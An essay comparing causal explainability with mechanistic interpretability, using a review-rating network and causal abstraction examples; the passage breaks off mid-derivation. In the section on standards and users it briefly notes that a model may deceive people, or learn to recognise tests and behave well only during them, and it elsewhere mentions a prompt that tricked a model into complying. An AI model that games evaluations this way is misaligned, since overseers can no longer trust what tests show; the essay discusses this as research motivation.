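# Causal and Mechanistic Explanations of AI: Can They Share One Framework?

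## Two ways of explaining an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complicated to understand by looking at them. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are large stacks of simple, connected numerical units. A training procedure sets the strengths of the connections, so nobody wrote down the rule by which the network turns an input into an output. Two research traditions address this problem. Causal explainability explains an output by identifying what would have changed it. Mechanistic interpretability (a name with several meanings in the literature) explains it by identifying parts inside the trained network and working out how they produce the behaviour together.

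Suppose a network reads a restaurant review and predicts a rating from one to five stars. *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) presents a test set for this task, based on 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect of the dinner (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest the same. This gave 15,089 texts, each rated by five workers. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and the same review with terrible lobster gets two.

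A causal explanation of the network's rating is a statement about such changes: had the food been bad, the network would have given fewer stars. Abraham and colleagues found that changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised those of BERT, an early language model they had trained for the task, by 1.90. A mechanistic explanation of the same rating would be about what happens inside the network. For example, one pattern of numbers in the middle layers might stand for praise of the food and another for complaints about the service, and later layers might weigh the two to produce a rating.

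Both explanations answer "why four stars?", but neither contains the other. The same causal explanation could be true of two networks with very different internal structures, and a mechanistic explanation could describe every connection in a network without mentioning a dinner.

### The vocabulary of causes

Causal explainability takes most of its terms from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The central one is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from its direct causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write the equation for a variable as vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). Here paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes within the model (its "parents") and uᵢ for background factors from outside it. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model.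 For the review, two of the equations would be

Text ← f(Food, Service, Ambiance, Noise, U)

Rating ← N(Text)

where N is the network and U covers whatever else about the diner and the evening shaped the wording. The arrows run one way. Rewriting the review changes the rating and does nothing to the lobster.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. So do(Food = good) describes a dinner at which the food is good regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. This differs from selecting the reviews in which the food happened to be good. Restaurants with good kitchens may well have good waiters too, so comparing those reviews with the others could mix the effect of the food with that of the service. The intervention changes the food but leaves the service as it was.

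A counterfactual concerns one particular case: what would have happened in it had something been different. Given a structural causal model, the calculation has three steps. One infers the background factors from what actually happened, makes the intervention, and recomputes everything downstream with those background factors held constant. For the lobster review this means the same diner on the same evening with the same rude waiter, and a terrible lobster. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, separate two results of the calculation, the text that the diner would have written and the rating that the network would have given to that text. Subtracting the actual rating from the counterfactual one gives the effect of the concept in this single case:

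effect of Food changing from c to c′ = N(text with Food = c′) − N(text with Food = c)

Nobody can observe what a diner would have written about a different dinner, so Abraham and colleagues used the crowdworkers' rewritten text instead. Toker and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a human edit only approximates the text that the same background factors would have produced. Their own test sets cover disease descriptions, CVs and workplace interviews instead of restaurants. A language model writes the texts as one component of a structural causal model that the researchers specified in full. They can therefore change one concept, hold the background factors constant and generate the exact counterfactual, though it is exact only for that invented model.

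Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which Bareinboim and colleagues match to everyday activities.

| Rung | Activity | Question about the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Does the network give more stars to reviews that praise the food? |
| Intervention | Doing | How would its ratings change, on average, if the kitchens served good food? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this diner's review have earned fewer stars had the lobster been terrible? |

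The order matters because evidence from a lower rung is rarely enough to answer a question on a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for almost all structural causal models, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. A researcher can't tell from reviews and ratings alone, however many there are, how better kitchens would affect the ratings. That requires either an experiment or some prior knowledge of the causal structure, such as which variables affect which.

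### The vocabulary of parts

A network computes in layers. Its input, a⁽⁰⁾, is the review in numerical form, and layer l computes a list of numbers, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), from the list before it. Each number in a⁽ˡ⁾ is an activation, the value one unit produces for this input. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in the review changes activations from the first layer onwards.

A layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a direction in that space, or a subspace of several dimensions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this purely geometric definition and treats whether a feature means anything to humans as a separate, empirical question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) instead describes features as human-interpretable properties that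 activations encode, which makes meaning part of the definition. The geometric definition is safer because it makes "this direction encodes good food" a claim that an experiment can refute.

Directions are useful to study because the features people can understand often don't line up with single units, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. The feature "good food" might correspond to a weighted sum of many activations, each of which also responds to other things.

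A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. In the review network, a circuit for food might include early units that respond to words of praise, an attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another) that links "excellent" to "lobster", and later units that push the rating up. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two phases of this work. Researchers first look for the smallest part of the network responsible for the behaviour, and then give each piece of it an explanation that a human can follow. They can succeed at the first phase and fail at the second.

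To find candidate features, many researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property from the activations. In the review network, a probe might predict from the sixth layer whether the diner liked the food. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it does not show whether later layers use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this limit with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent the word.

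A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being told what to look for. It is a second small network that re-expresses a list of activations a as a longer list z, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the activations from z. Training makes two quantities small at once, the error of the rebuilt version â and the total size of the entries in z:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The constant λ sets the weight on sparsity, though some newer designs enforce sparsity by other means. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) contrasts sparse autoencoders with the classic use of autoencoders for compression, where z is shorter than the original list. In a sparse autoencoder, z can be longer, as long as only a few entries are active for any given input. With luck, one entry is active when a review praises the food and zero otherwise.

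What counts as "few" depends on how many features there are to choose from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers, and one ready-made sparse autoencoder per layer, in versions with roughly 100 features active at a time. Together, the autoencoders have 425,984 features, compared with 239,616 ordinary units in the model's feedforward layers. Between an input and an altered copy, about 10,700 to 31,100 features changed value and so were candidates for explaining the difference in output.

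Activation patching is the experiment that goes beyond looking. The researcher overwrites some activations while the network is running and measures the change in output. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output, such as the number of stars, z₁ is the value that the chosen activations naturally take on input x, and z₂ is the replacement. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a run on a different input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose to reserve the name interchange intervention for the last of these. To carry one out on the review network, one would run the terrible-lobster review, record the supposed good-food feature, paste that value into a run on the excellent-lobster review, and see how many stars disappear.

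*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used a few simple examples to find a direction for positive and negative sentiment inside a language model, then tested it on real reviews that the model classified as positive or negative. Reversing the value along that direction in a single layer flipped the model's label 53.5% of the time. That is a large effect for one direction, though nearly half the labels did not change.

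### Where the two traditions came from

The modern causal tradition owes much to a legal problem. In 2017 lawyers were debating whether the GDPR, the European Union's new data protection regulation, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and how a company could honour such a right when a decision came from millions of interacting variables. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, without explaining how the variables interact. For example, a bank can tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can then contest the decision or act on the information, and the bank has disclosed nothing about how the algorithm works. The paper itself contrasts this with the mechanistic approach, noting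 that "explanation" in the existing literature usually meant conveying an algorithm's internal logic, whereas a counterfactual describes how the decision depended on external facts.

Advice of this sort can be useless if it asks for the impossible. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun and colleagues restricted the suggested changes to ones a person could make, which excludes changes such as lowering one's age. Their tools could also prove that no such change existed for some applicants. Other work replaced the usual importance scores with causal quantities. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) defines an input's causal attribution as the average output when an intervention sets that input to a given value, measured against a baseline.

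The counterfactuals of 2017 required no knowledge of how the world's variables affect one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that without this knowledge they can recommend larger changes than necessary. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves the loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, so the applicant is $25,000 short. If only one number changes, the applicant must earn $100,000 or have $30,000 in the bank. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary. A rise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 in savings, which is enough for approval because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. An applicant who aimed for $100,000 would be seeking a rise two and a half times as large as necessary.

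Mechanistic work is older. Mueller and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues published the training algorithm that made neural networks popular and inspected every weight and activation of their small networks to see what rule each had learned. Networks soon became too large to inspect this way. Through the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules automatically, and in the 2010s they turned to visualisations, maps of influential inputs and then probes. Nearly all of these methods relied on correlation. Sparse autoencoders also date from this period, though the early ones worked directly on images and found features such as edges.

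Around 2017 and 2018 some researchers began to force individual units on or off. In 2020 Vig and colleagues used Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects to measure how much single units and attention heads contributed to a language model's output. The same year, Olah and colleagues, who studied image-recognition networks, set out a programme of studying networks through features and circuits. Others applied it to language models from 2021. In 2023 researchers began to use sparse autoencoders to find features in language models, and researchers later built circuits from those features.

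### Interventions on both sides

Mechanistic research also studies causes, rather than merely describing parts. Geiger and colleagues hold that causality is core to mechanistic interpretability, and they point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which people who study the weather or the brain cannot do. Joshi and colleagues apply every rung of the causal ladder to a network's internals. Using the example of a language model refusing harmful requests, they ask whether the activations at some layer predict refusal, whether overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, and, for a particular prompt that tricked the model into complying, what change to the activations would have made it refuse.

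Conversely, several of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested on the effect of food and service work on the network's internal representations. One of them repeatedly trains linear classifiers to detect a concept in the activations and removes the directions that the classifiers rely on. It tied for best on one of three measures, though most methods did worse than simply looking up another real review with the desired qualities. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) later used the same reviews for mechanistic research. It appended words such as "The food was" to a review so that a language model would continue with a positive or negative adjective, and used the data both to locate concepts in the model's activations and to intervene on them.

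Not every mechanistic method is causal. Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational because training one involves no intervention on the network, while most circuit research does intervene. Still, the overlap is large enough for *Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) to offer a translation table in which a feature is a causal variable, a circuit is a causal graph and a patch is a do-operation. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) goes further and calls mechanistic interpretability a successful case of exact causal discovery, carried out on the network's own computation.

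Geiger and colleagues draw the restaurant example as a single causal model, in which the qualities of the dinner affect the text, the text affects the hidden layers, and the hidden layers affect the stars. Both do(Food = bad) and a patch in the sixth layer are operations on this model. But suppose that bad food lowers a review's rating by two stars, and that overwriting the supposed good-food feature barely lowers it. The researcher may have the wrong feature. The feature may also be right, but the network may have a second route from the text to the rating. Or the two experiments may have measured different quantities, in which case they don't conflict. Putting everything in one diagram isn't enough to decide between these possibilities. Can one set of terms state both kinds of explanation, compare them when they seem to disagree, and combine them into a single account of why this review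 got four stars?

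## Why the two remain separate and what a common vocabulary needs

Causal explainability and mechanistic interpretability remain separate even though they share many methods. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) described causality and explainable AI as fields that had developed separately, and noted a lack of reviews covering both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability of more than 170 pages, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it works on the network's internals and uses interventions to establish causes. Although it requires causal evidence, the survey does not cover causal abstraction (the theory of when a simple causal model and a detailed one agree) in depth, because it "requires a different theoretical framework". Yet it gives a full chapter to methods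 that trace behaviour back to the training data, which by its own account fail the two criteria.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Part of the separation is social. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the word in four senses, two about technique and two about people. Consider a probe that predicts from the review network's activations whether a review praises the food:

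| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Does the probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms in the network's intermediate representations | Only if an intervention follows |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Research by the mechanistic interpretability community | It depends who trained it |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes |

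A study can be causal without being mechanistic in either technical sense. The rewritten restaurant reviews used by Abraham and colleagues, for example, are good evidence about causes, but they fail both technical tests because they involve only inputs and outputs.

Some researchers want a sense even narrower than the narrow technical one, requiring an explanation to trace the whole causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work. It would exclude the discovery of induction heads, for example, because they cover only one part of the pathway. Induction heads are attention heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires an end-to-end account. It defines the field by explanations that are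 falsifiable, causal-mechanistic, about the model itself and "ontic", meaning they refer to things that really exist. This definition is meant to separate the field from concept-based interpretability, the category in which Abraham and colleagues place the methods they tested.

The cultural senses come from how two communities formed. By 2016 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, were publishing studies of linguistic structure inside networks, and from 2018 they had their own workshop. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from maps of influential pixels. When the circuits programme turned to language models, it attracted people from outside the field, many of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023 these newcomers published mostly on blogs, forums and chat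 servers, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. The language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. By then the boundary between the communities had little to do with method. One popular guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper it credited with the technique as mechanistic. Many language researchers have since adopted the label themselves, partly because it attracted funding and students.

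The quarrel between the two communities is separate from the division between causal and mechanistic explanation, since both studied the insides of networks, but it helps explain why technical terms spread without agreed definitions. Saphra and Wiegreffe remarked in 2024 that current mechanistic research rarely referred to causality, even though its name derives from "causal mechanisms". Barez and colleagues insist on interventions, which suggests that this has begun to change, and they report that the scattered communities have been converging. The causal and mechanistic traditions also differ in what they study and what they accept as an answer, and shared workshops will not remove those differences.

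### Systems and units

The finding that bad food lowers a review's rating by about two stars describes a system of dinners, diners, texts and a network. If diners in another city rarely mentioned the food, the effect would be smaller there, even with the same network. A patching experiment on a fixed set of reviews describes only the network, so the habits of diners elsewhere do not affect its result.

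Geiger and colleagues put both systems into one diagram, but a claim can still be about only part of it. They show that dropping every variable except the food and the stars leaves a valid causal model that doesn't include the network. Two researchers could both say they had explained the rating while talking about different systems. With a common vocabulary, researchers must therefore specify the system by stating which variables their causal model contains and which background conditions it assumes.

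The units differ as well. In Geiger and colleagues' version of the restaurant model, Food has just three values: good, bad and unknown. The activations in a layer come without names. Suppose that two units in a toy network respond to food f and service s as follows:

a₁ = f + s

a₂ = f − s

Good food (f = 1) with rude service (s = −1) gives a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2. To make the food bad without changing the service, a researcher has to change both units, to a₁ = −2 and a₂ = 0. Changing only a₁ to −2 gives f = 0 and s = −2, which means mediocre food and service twice as rude as before. Ordinary interventions replace everything that determines a chosen unit, so they cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over several overlapping units. Geiger and colleagues solve this by translating the activations into new coordinates, changing one coordinate and translating back. In the toy network, the new coordinates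 are f = (a₁ + a₂)/2 and s = (a₁ − a₂)/2.

This arithmetic doesn't show that f has anything to do with food. Researchers often have a language model name features from the texts that activate them, and these names can mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found features whose automatic descriptions matched neither the texts that activated them nor their effects when used to steer the model. Some features that seemed to represent a coherent concept were responding to particular words in particular contexts. A vocabulary for both traditions therefore needs an alignment map, a function that specifies which states of the network correspond to which values of each named variable. Researchers also need to treat this map as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

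### Interventions and levels

Joshi and colleagues list where an experimenter can intervene in a language model: the input, the activations, representations computed from the activations, and the parameters (the strengths of the connections). The list covers nearly all mechanistic research and some causal research, but it leaves out the things a text describes, such as the lobster in a restaurant review. Even editing the review, as the crowdworkers did, only approximates changing the dinner itself.

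Joshi and colleagues note that a patch inside the network also changes how the rest of the network processes the variable, so the measured effect may depend on where the new values came from, how the researcher inserted them and how strong they were. Filling a layer with zeros, for example, could put the network in a state that no review would produce. An explanation should therefore specify the interventions it covers. To join the two traditions, it must also identify which change inside the network is supposed to match which change to the text or the dinner.

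Causal and mechanistic explanations also differ in level. Someone studying the effect of food on ratings can treat the whole network as a single arrow from text to stars. Mechanistic research examines what happens between the two, and can describe it in terms of layers, attention heads, features or single units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this with the life sciences, where mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. One explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. In their view, no single level is the mechanistic one.

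The choice between levels is also a practical problem. Depending on the settings researchers choose, a sparse autoencoder may produce one broad feature or several finer ones, and Williams and colleagues observe that researchers lack a principled basis for deciding between the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) identifies dividing a system into meaningful parts as the main challenge that mechanistic interpretability shares with cognitive science. A single-level causal graph has arrows for causes but no symbol for "is part of". The sixth layer is part of the network that produces the rating, and being part of that network is different from being an earlier cause of it. A common vocabulary must therefore let researchers specify which components make up each higher-level variable or arrow.

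### Standards and users

In causal explainability, an explanation succeeds if it gets a stated quantity right under stated assumptions. Toker and colleagues score explanations of single predictions against the effect of a concept in that case, and explanations of a model's general behaviour against the average effect over a population. Mechanistic research has no such common standard, and Barez and colleagues describe its metrics as incompatible. People use sparse autoencoders, circuits and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change what a model does) to steer models, but researchers judge each by a different measure. They judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they rebuild the activations, circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much the behaviour changes.

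Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate every method on five dimensions: whether its scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable its results are, whether the identified parts are causally responsible, and whether humans can understand and use the explanation. Under causal responsibility they define two scores for a set of components S:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S overwritten) / (normal performance)

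sufficiency = (performance with everything except S overwritten) / (normal performance)

Suppose the review network has two routes from the text to the stars, and either is enough to produce the rating. Overwriting one route leaves performance unchanged, so its necessity is 0. Overwriting everything except that route also leaves performance unchanged, so its sufficiency is 1. The other route gets the same scores. "This circuit explains the rating" is then true if explaining means being sufficient, but false if it means being necessary, and we can't tell from a perfect sufficiency score that a second circuit exists. Barez and colleagues say that many behaviours do depend on several redundant pathways, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

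Under Geiger and colleagues' general definition of partial faithfulness, the percentage depends on how the researcher compares the network with the simpler model, which interventions they test, and how they combine the results. The same circuit could score 80% on one selection of reviews and 60% on another.

Readers can therefore assess a claim only if it specifies an estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), a measure of how closely the explanation fits, and an equivalence class (the rival explanations that fit the available evidence equally well). Researchers in causal inference are used to stating the estimand and the equivalence class, while mechanistic researchers have more practice at measuring partial fit.

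The standards differ partly because different people use the explanations. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. A refused loan applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and cannot alter the activations in the bank's model. A safety researcher may want to know whether a model would deceive people in untested situations. Barez and colleagues argue that watching outputs is not enough for this, because a model can learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them.

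Scope also varies within each tradition. Some circuit research explains a model's output for one prompt, while other work explains a capability across a set of prompts. If the developers update a model after release, the earlier evidence describes a model that is no longer running. This matters as much to the applicant as to the safety researcher, because someone who spends a year raising their salary needs the explanation to hold for the model the bank uses by then. Anyone giving an explanation should state which cases, inputs and model version it covers.

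### One word, several meanings

The field's own terms show what happens when researchers leave these things unstated. Geiger and colleagues found at least three uses of "activation patching". Some papers mean only interchange interventions. Others include ablations, which replace activations with zeros or averages, and at least one includes arbitrary transformations that resemble steering. On the review network these would be three different experiments:

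- Pasting in values from the terrible-lobster review tests whether those activations carry the difference between the two reviews.
- Replacing the activations with zeros tests whether the network relies on them at all.
- Adding a multiple of the supposed good-food direction tests whether that direction can push the rating up or down.

There is no reason to expect the same number of stars from each. Someone who reads only that "patching the food feature" lowered the rating by 0.8 stars could not tell which question the patching was meant to answer.

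The term "feature" is used even less consistently. According to Joshi and colleagues, mechanistic researchers use it for single units, directions in activation space, the entries of a sparse autoencoder and the nodes of a circuit. In causal representation learning, which studies when hidden causal variables can be recovered from data, the features of interest are the hidden factors that generated the data. Saphra and Wiegreffe add an older and more widespread use, in which features are the numbers that represent a piece of data, whether a person designed them or a network learned them. Even Barez and colleagues, who set out to make the terminology more precise, are not entirely consistent. They say that a concept need not be one that humans can describe, then use "feature" for any representation of a human-interpretable concept.

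Williams and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as good food. A researcher who reports having "found the good-food feature" may have shown that a direction affects the rating or that the direction represents good food, and each claim needs its own evidence.

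The meaning of "mechanism" varies just as much. Geiger and colleagues define a mechanism as the function that sets one variable from the values of others, so the review network has a mechanism for every activation. Barez and colleagues use the word for the organisation of activations, representations or transformations that together produce a behaviour. Williams and colleagues follow philosophers of science in defining a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Under either of the last two definitions, the network could have a single mechanism for rating reviews. A researcher who reports finding "the mechanism" could therefore mean one equation or most of the network.

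### A translation table and its conditions

In *Understanding Language Models 1*, Song tries to connect the two vocabularies directly. The table below lists Song's four translations, and the third column states what else must be true for each one to hold.

| Mechanistic term | Causal translation | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Causal variable | The evidence favours this set of features over other descriptions of the same activations |
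| Circuit | Causal graph | The omitted connections make no difference under the interventions considered |
| Patching, ablation or steering | Intervention, or do-operation | The target is inside the network, and the researcher states exactly how the operation changes it |
| "This circuit explains behaviour B" | A counterfactual claim about B under changes to the circuit's variables | The researcher says what stays fixed and how the variables correspond to activations |

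The feature row has the most serious difficulty, which Song acknowledges. Write the activations as x = WA, where the columns of W are feature directions and A holds the strength of each feature. For any invertible matrix R,

x = WA = (WR)(R⁻¹A)

so a different set of directions with different strengths gives exactly the same activations. In the toy network, one researcher could describe the two units in terms of food and service. Another could use f + s and f − s, and call them "overall quality" and "how far the food outshone the service". Both descriptions reproduce every activation. Song's answer is that sparsity gives a reason to prefer one description, since the better set of features is the one in which few are active at a time. Joshi and colleagues reply that several sparse descriptions can fit about equally well, so sparsity helps to choose between candidates without guaranteeing that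 the winner is a causal variable.

In the circuit row, a missing arrow means different things in the two columns. Karimi's *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* gives the usual definition of a causal graph, in which the arrows represent the direct causal relationships in the structural equations, so a missing arrow means there is no direct effect. A connection that a researcher leaves out of a circuit may still have an effect, but one too small to matter for the behaviour under study. Components outside a circuit may also handle unusual inputs, as Barez and colleagues warn. The circuit can therefore be an adequate causal graph for ordinary restaurant reviews but the wrong graph for sarcastic ones.

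The patching row is nearly right. Overwriting an activation with a fixed value is a do-operation in the strict sense. Steering usually adds to the existing value, and Joshi and colleagues use a more general notation for such changes. However, no patch is equivalent to do(Food = bad), because the dinner is outside the network.

The last row defines "explains" as a counterfactual claim, and Joshi and colleagues object that patching alone gives evidence only about interventions. The objection has limited force when the variables are activations. A network without randomness computes everything from its input and parameters, so rerunning the same review with one activation changed shows what the network would have done. The objection is stronger when the variable is meant to represent "good food", because the rerun then gives the right counterfactual only if the alignment map is correct. It is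 stronger still when the question is what this diner would have written about a different meal.

All four rows concern the inside of the network, because Song wrote the table to connect mechanistic interpretability with causal representation learning. The table has no translation for a changed dinner or a raised salary, and it leaves out the relation between levels, the degree of fit and the cases to which a claim applies.

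### Six requirements

A proposal for joining the two traditions can be judged by whether it lets researchers state each of the following about an explanation:

1. **System.** Whether it describes the network, the world around it or both, with the variables it includes and the conditions it assumes.
2. **Correspondence.** Which states of the network count as which values of each named variable.
3. **Interventions.** Which changes it covers, and which internal change should match which change to the input or the world.
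4. **Parts and wholes.** Which components make up each higher-level variable or arrow.
5. **Claim, fit and rivals.** The exact quantity claimed, how closely the explanation fits, and which other explanations the evidence has not excluded.
6. **Scope.** The cases, inputs and model versions for which it is supposed to hold.

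## The view that causal abstraction is the common language

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a detailed one. Geiger and colleagues argue that it gives mechanistic interpretability the common language it needs, and they extend it to methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs. Causal abstraction takes two complete models, one of the network and one of the proposed explanation, and tests whether they still agree when a researcher intervenes on both, whereas Song's translation table matches terms one by one.

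### The argument

In one sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network. Its weights and activation functions determine how each activation depends on earlier ones, so the network is a structural causal model whose equations we have in full.

But Millière and Buckner point out that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of what the model does in a particular context. It is often easy to write a simple algorithm that does the same task using concepts people understand. For the restaurant reviews, the algorithm might decide whether the text praises or criticises each aspect of the dinner and then add up the verdicts. But the network may work in a completely different way, in which case the algorithm is what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story. Their central question is therefore when a simple algorithm is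 a faithful simplification of a network whose details we know but can't follow.

The main attraction of causal abstraction is that experiments can test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Anyone who proposes an algorithm has to say which parts of the network correspond to which steps, and this implies predictions about what patching those parts will do. Since researchers can set activations exactly, nobody can blame a failed prediction on a bad measurement. The theory doesn't specify whether the right parts are single units, directions or whole attention heads, so that is a further hypothesis to test.

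### From cholesterol to neural networks

The theory started outside AI. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can both describe the same system. They used total cholesterol as an example of when this fails. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL by the same amount have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

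Temperature and pressure are a more successful simplification. One could predict what heating does to a litre of gas by computing the new motions of some 10²² particles and working out the temperature and pressure from them, or by reasoning about temperature and pressure directly. Both methods give the same result. Rubenstein and colleagues used this agreement to define an exact transformation. One map, τ, translates detailed states into simple ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, for every intervention on an agreed list.

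In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that this definition is too permissive. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and that the two variables are unrelated in another. If the only experiment allowed in the first model is to set X₁, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both variables to the same value, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link. This is possible because the definition allows ω to be chosen separately from τ, so Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. They also required every state of the simple model to correspond to some state of the detailed one.

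Constructive abstraction, the version they expected to be most useful, adds a partition of the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, plus a group of leftovers to ignore. In one of their examples, a detailed model of an election has 99 voters, and the simple model replaces them with three variables, the number of yes votes from each of three blocs of 33.

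Later research widened the range of interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) covered interventions that replace a variable's equation with another equation rather than with a constant. Geiger and colleagues went further by allowing interventions that modify the existing equation, which they needed for features that overlap in the same units.

### Two algorithms for one network

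Geiger and colleagues illustrate constructive abstraction with a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so Y₁ + Y₂ is always the distance between the two inputs. There are at least two natural explanations of what this network does.

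**Compare and pick.** Set C = 1 if x₁ > x₂ and C = 0 otherwise. Output C·x₁ + (1 − C)·x₂.

**Sum and difference.** Compute S = x₁ + x₂ and D = |x₁ − x₂|. Output (S + D) / 2.

Both algorithms give the right answer for every pair of positive numbers, so no test on inputs and outputs can separate them. Causal abstraction can, in four steps:

1. Write the network and the algorithm as causal models, L and H.
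2. Partition the network's units. Y₁ and Y₂ together correspond to C in one algorithm and to D in the other. Y₃ corresponds to S, while compare-and-pick has no counterpart for it, so it joins the leftovers.
3. Specify the alignment map. For C, the map gives 1 when Y₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise. For D, it gives Y₁ + Y₂.
4. Check that the two routes agree for every intervention i on complete groups of units: τ(L under i) = H under ω(i).

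For larger networks, researchers usually can't write the map in step 3 as a formula. Instead, they run an input through both the network and the algorithm, and map the units' values to the value the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If two inputs give the units identical values but give the variable different ones, the proposed alignment fails.

Now take (3, 5) as the base input, (7, 2) as the source, and patch Y₁ and Y₂ from the source into the base.

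| Run | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 5) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Source (7, 2) | 5 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Base with Y₁ and Y₂ from the source | 5 | 0 | 8 | 6.5 |

The matching intervention on compare-and-pick sets C to 1, its value on the source. The algorithm then picks the first number of the base, which is 3. The matching intervention on sum-and-difference sets D to 5 and leaves S at 8, which gives 6.5. Only sum-and-difference agrees with the network.

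This contradicts the paper, which does not include the patch. Geiger and colleagues derive compare-and-pick from the network by dropping Y₃, merging Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and reducing that variable to two values, and they present each result as an abstraction of the one before. The last reduction is the mistake. It discards how far apart the two numbers are, and the output depends on that distance. (The paper also prints the condition as Y₁ ≥ 0, which is always true because ReLU never gives a negative number. Changing it to Y₁ > 0, as above, gives the intended algorithm but does not save it.)

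Choosing other units doesn't help either. There are seven ways to choose one or more of the three hidden units, and patching them from the same source gives 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7, 7.5 or 8, but never 3. More generally, patching Y₁ and Y₂ from a source (s₁, s₂) into a base (b₁, b₂) gives

Z = (b₁ + b₂ + |s₁ − s₂|) / 2

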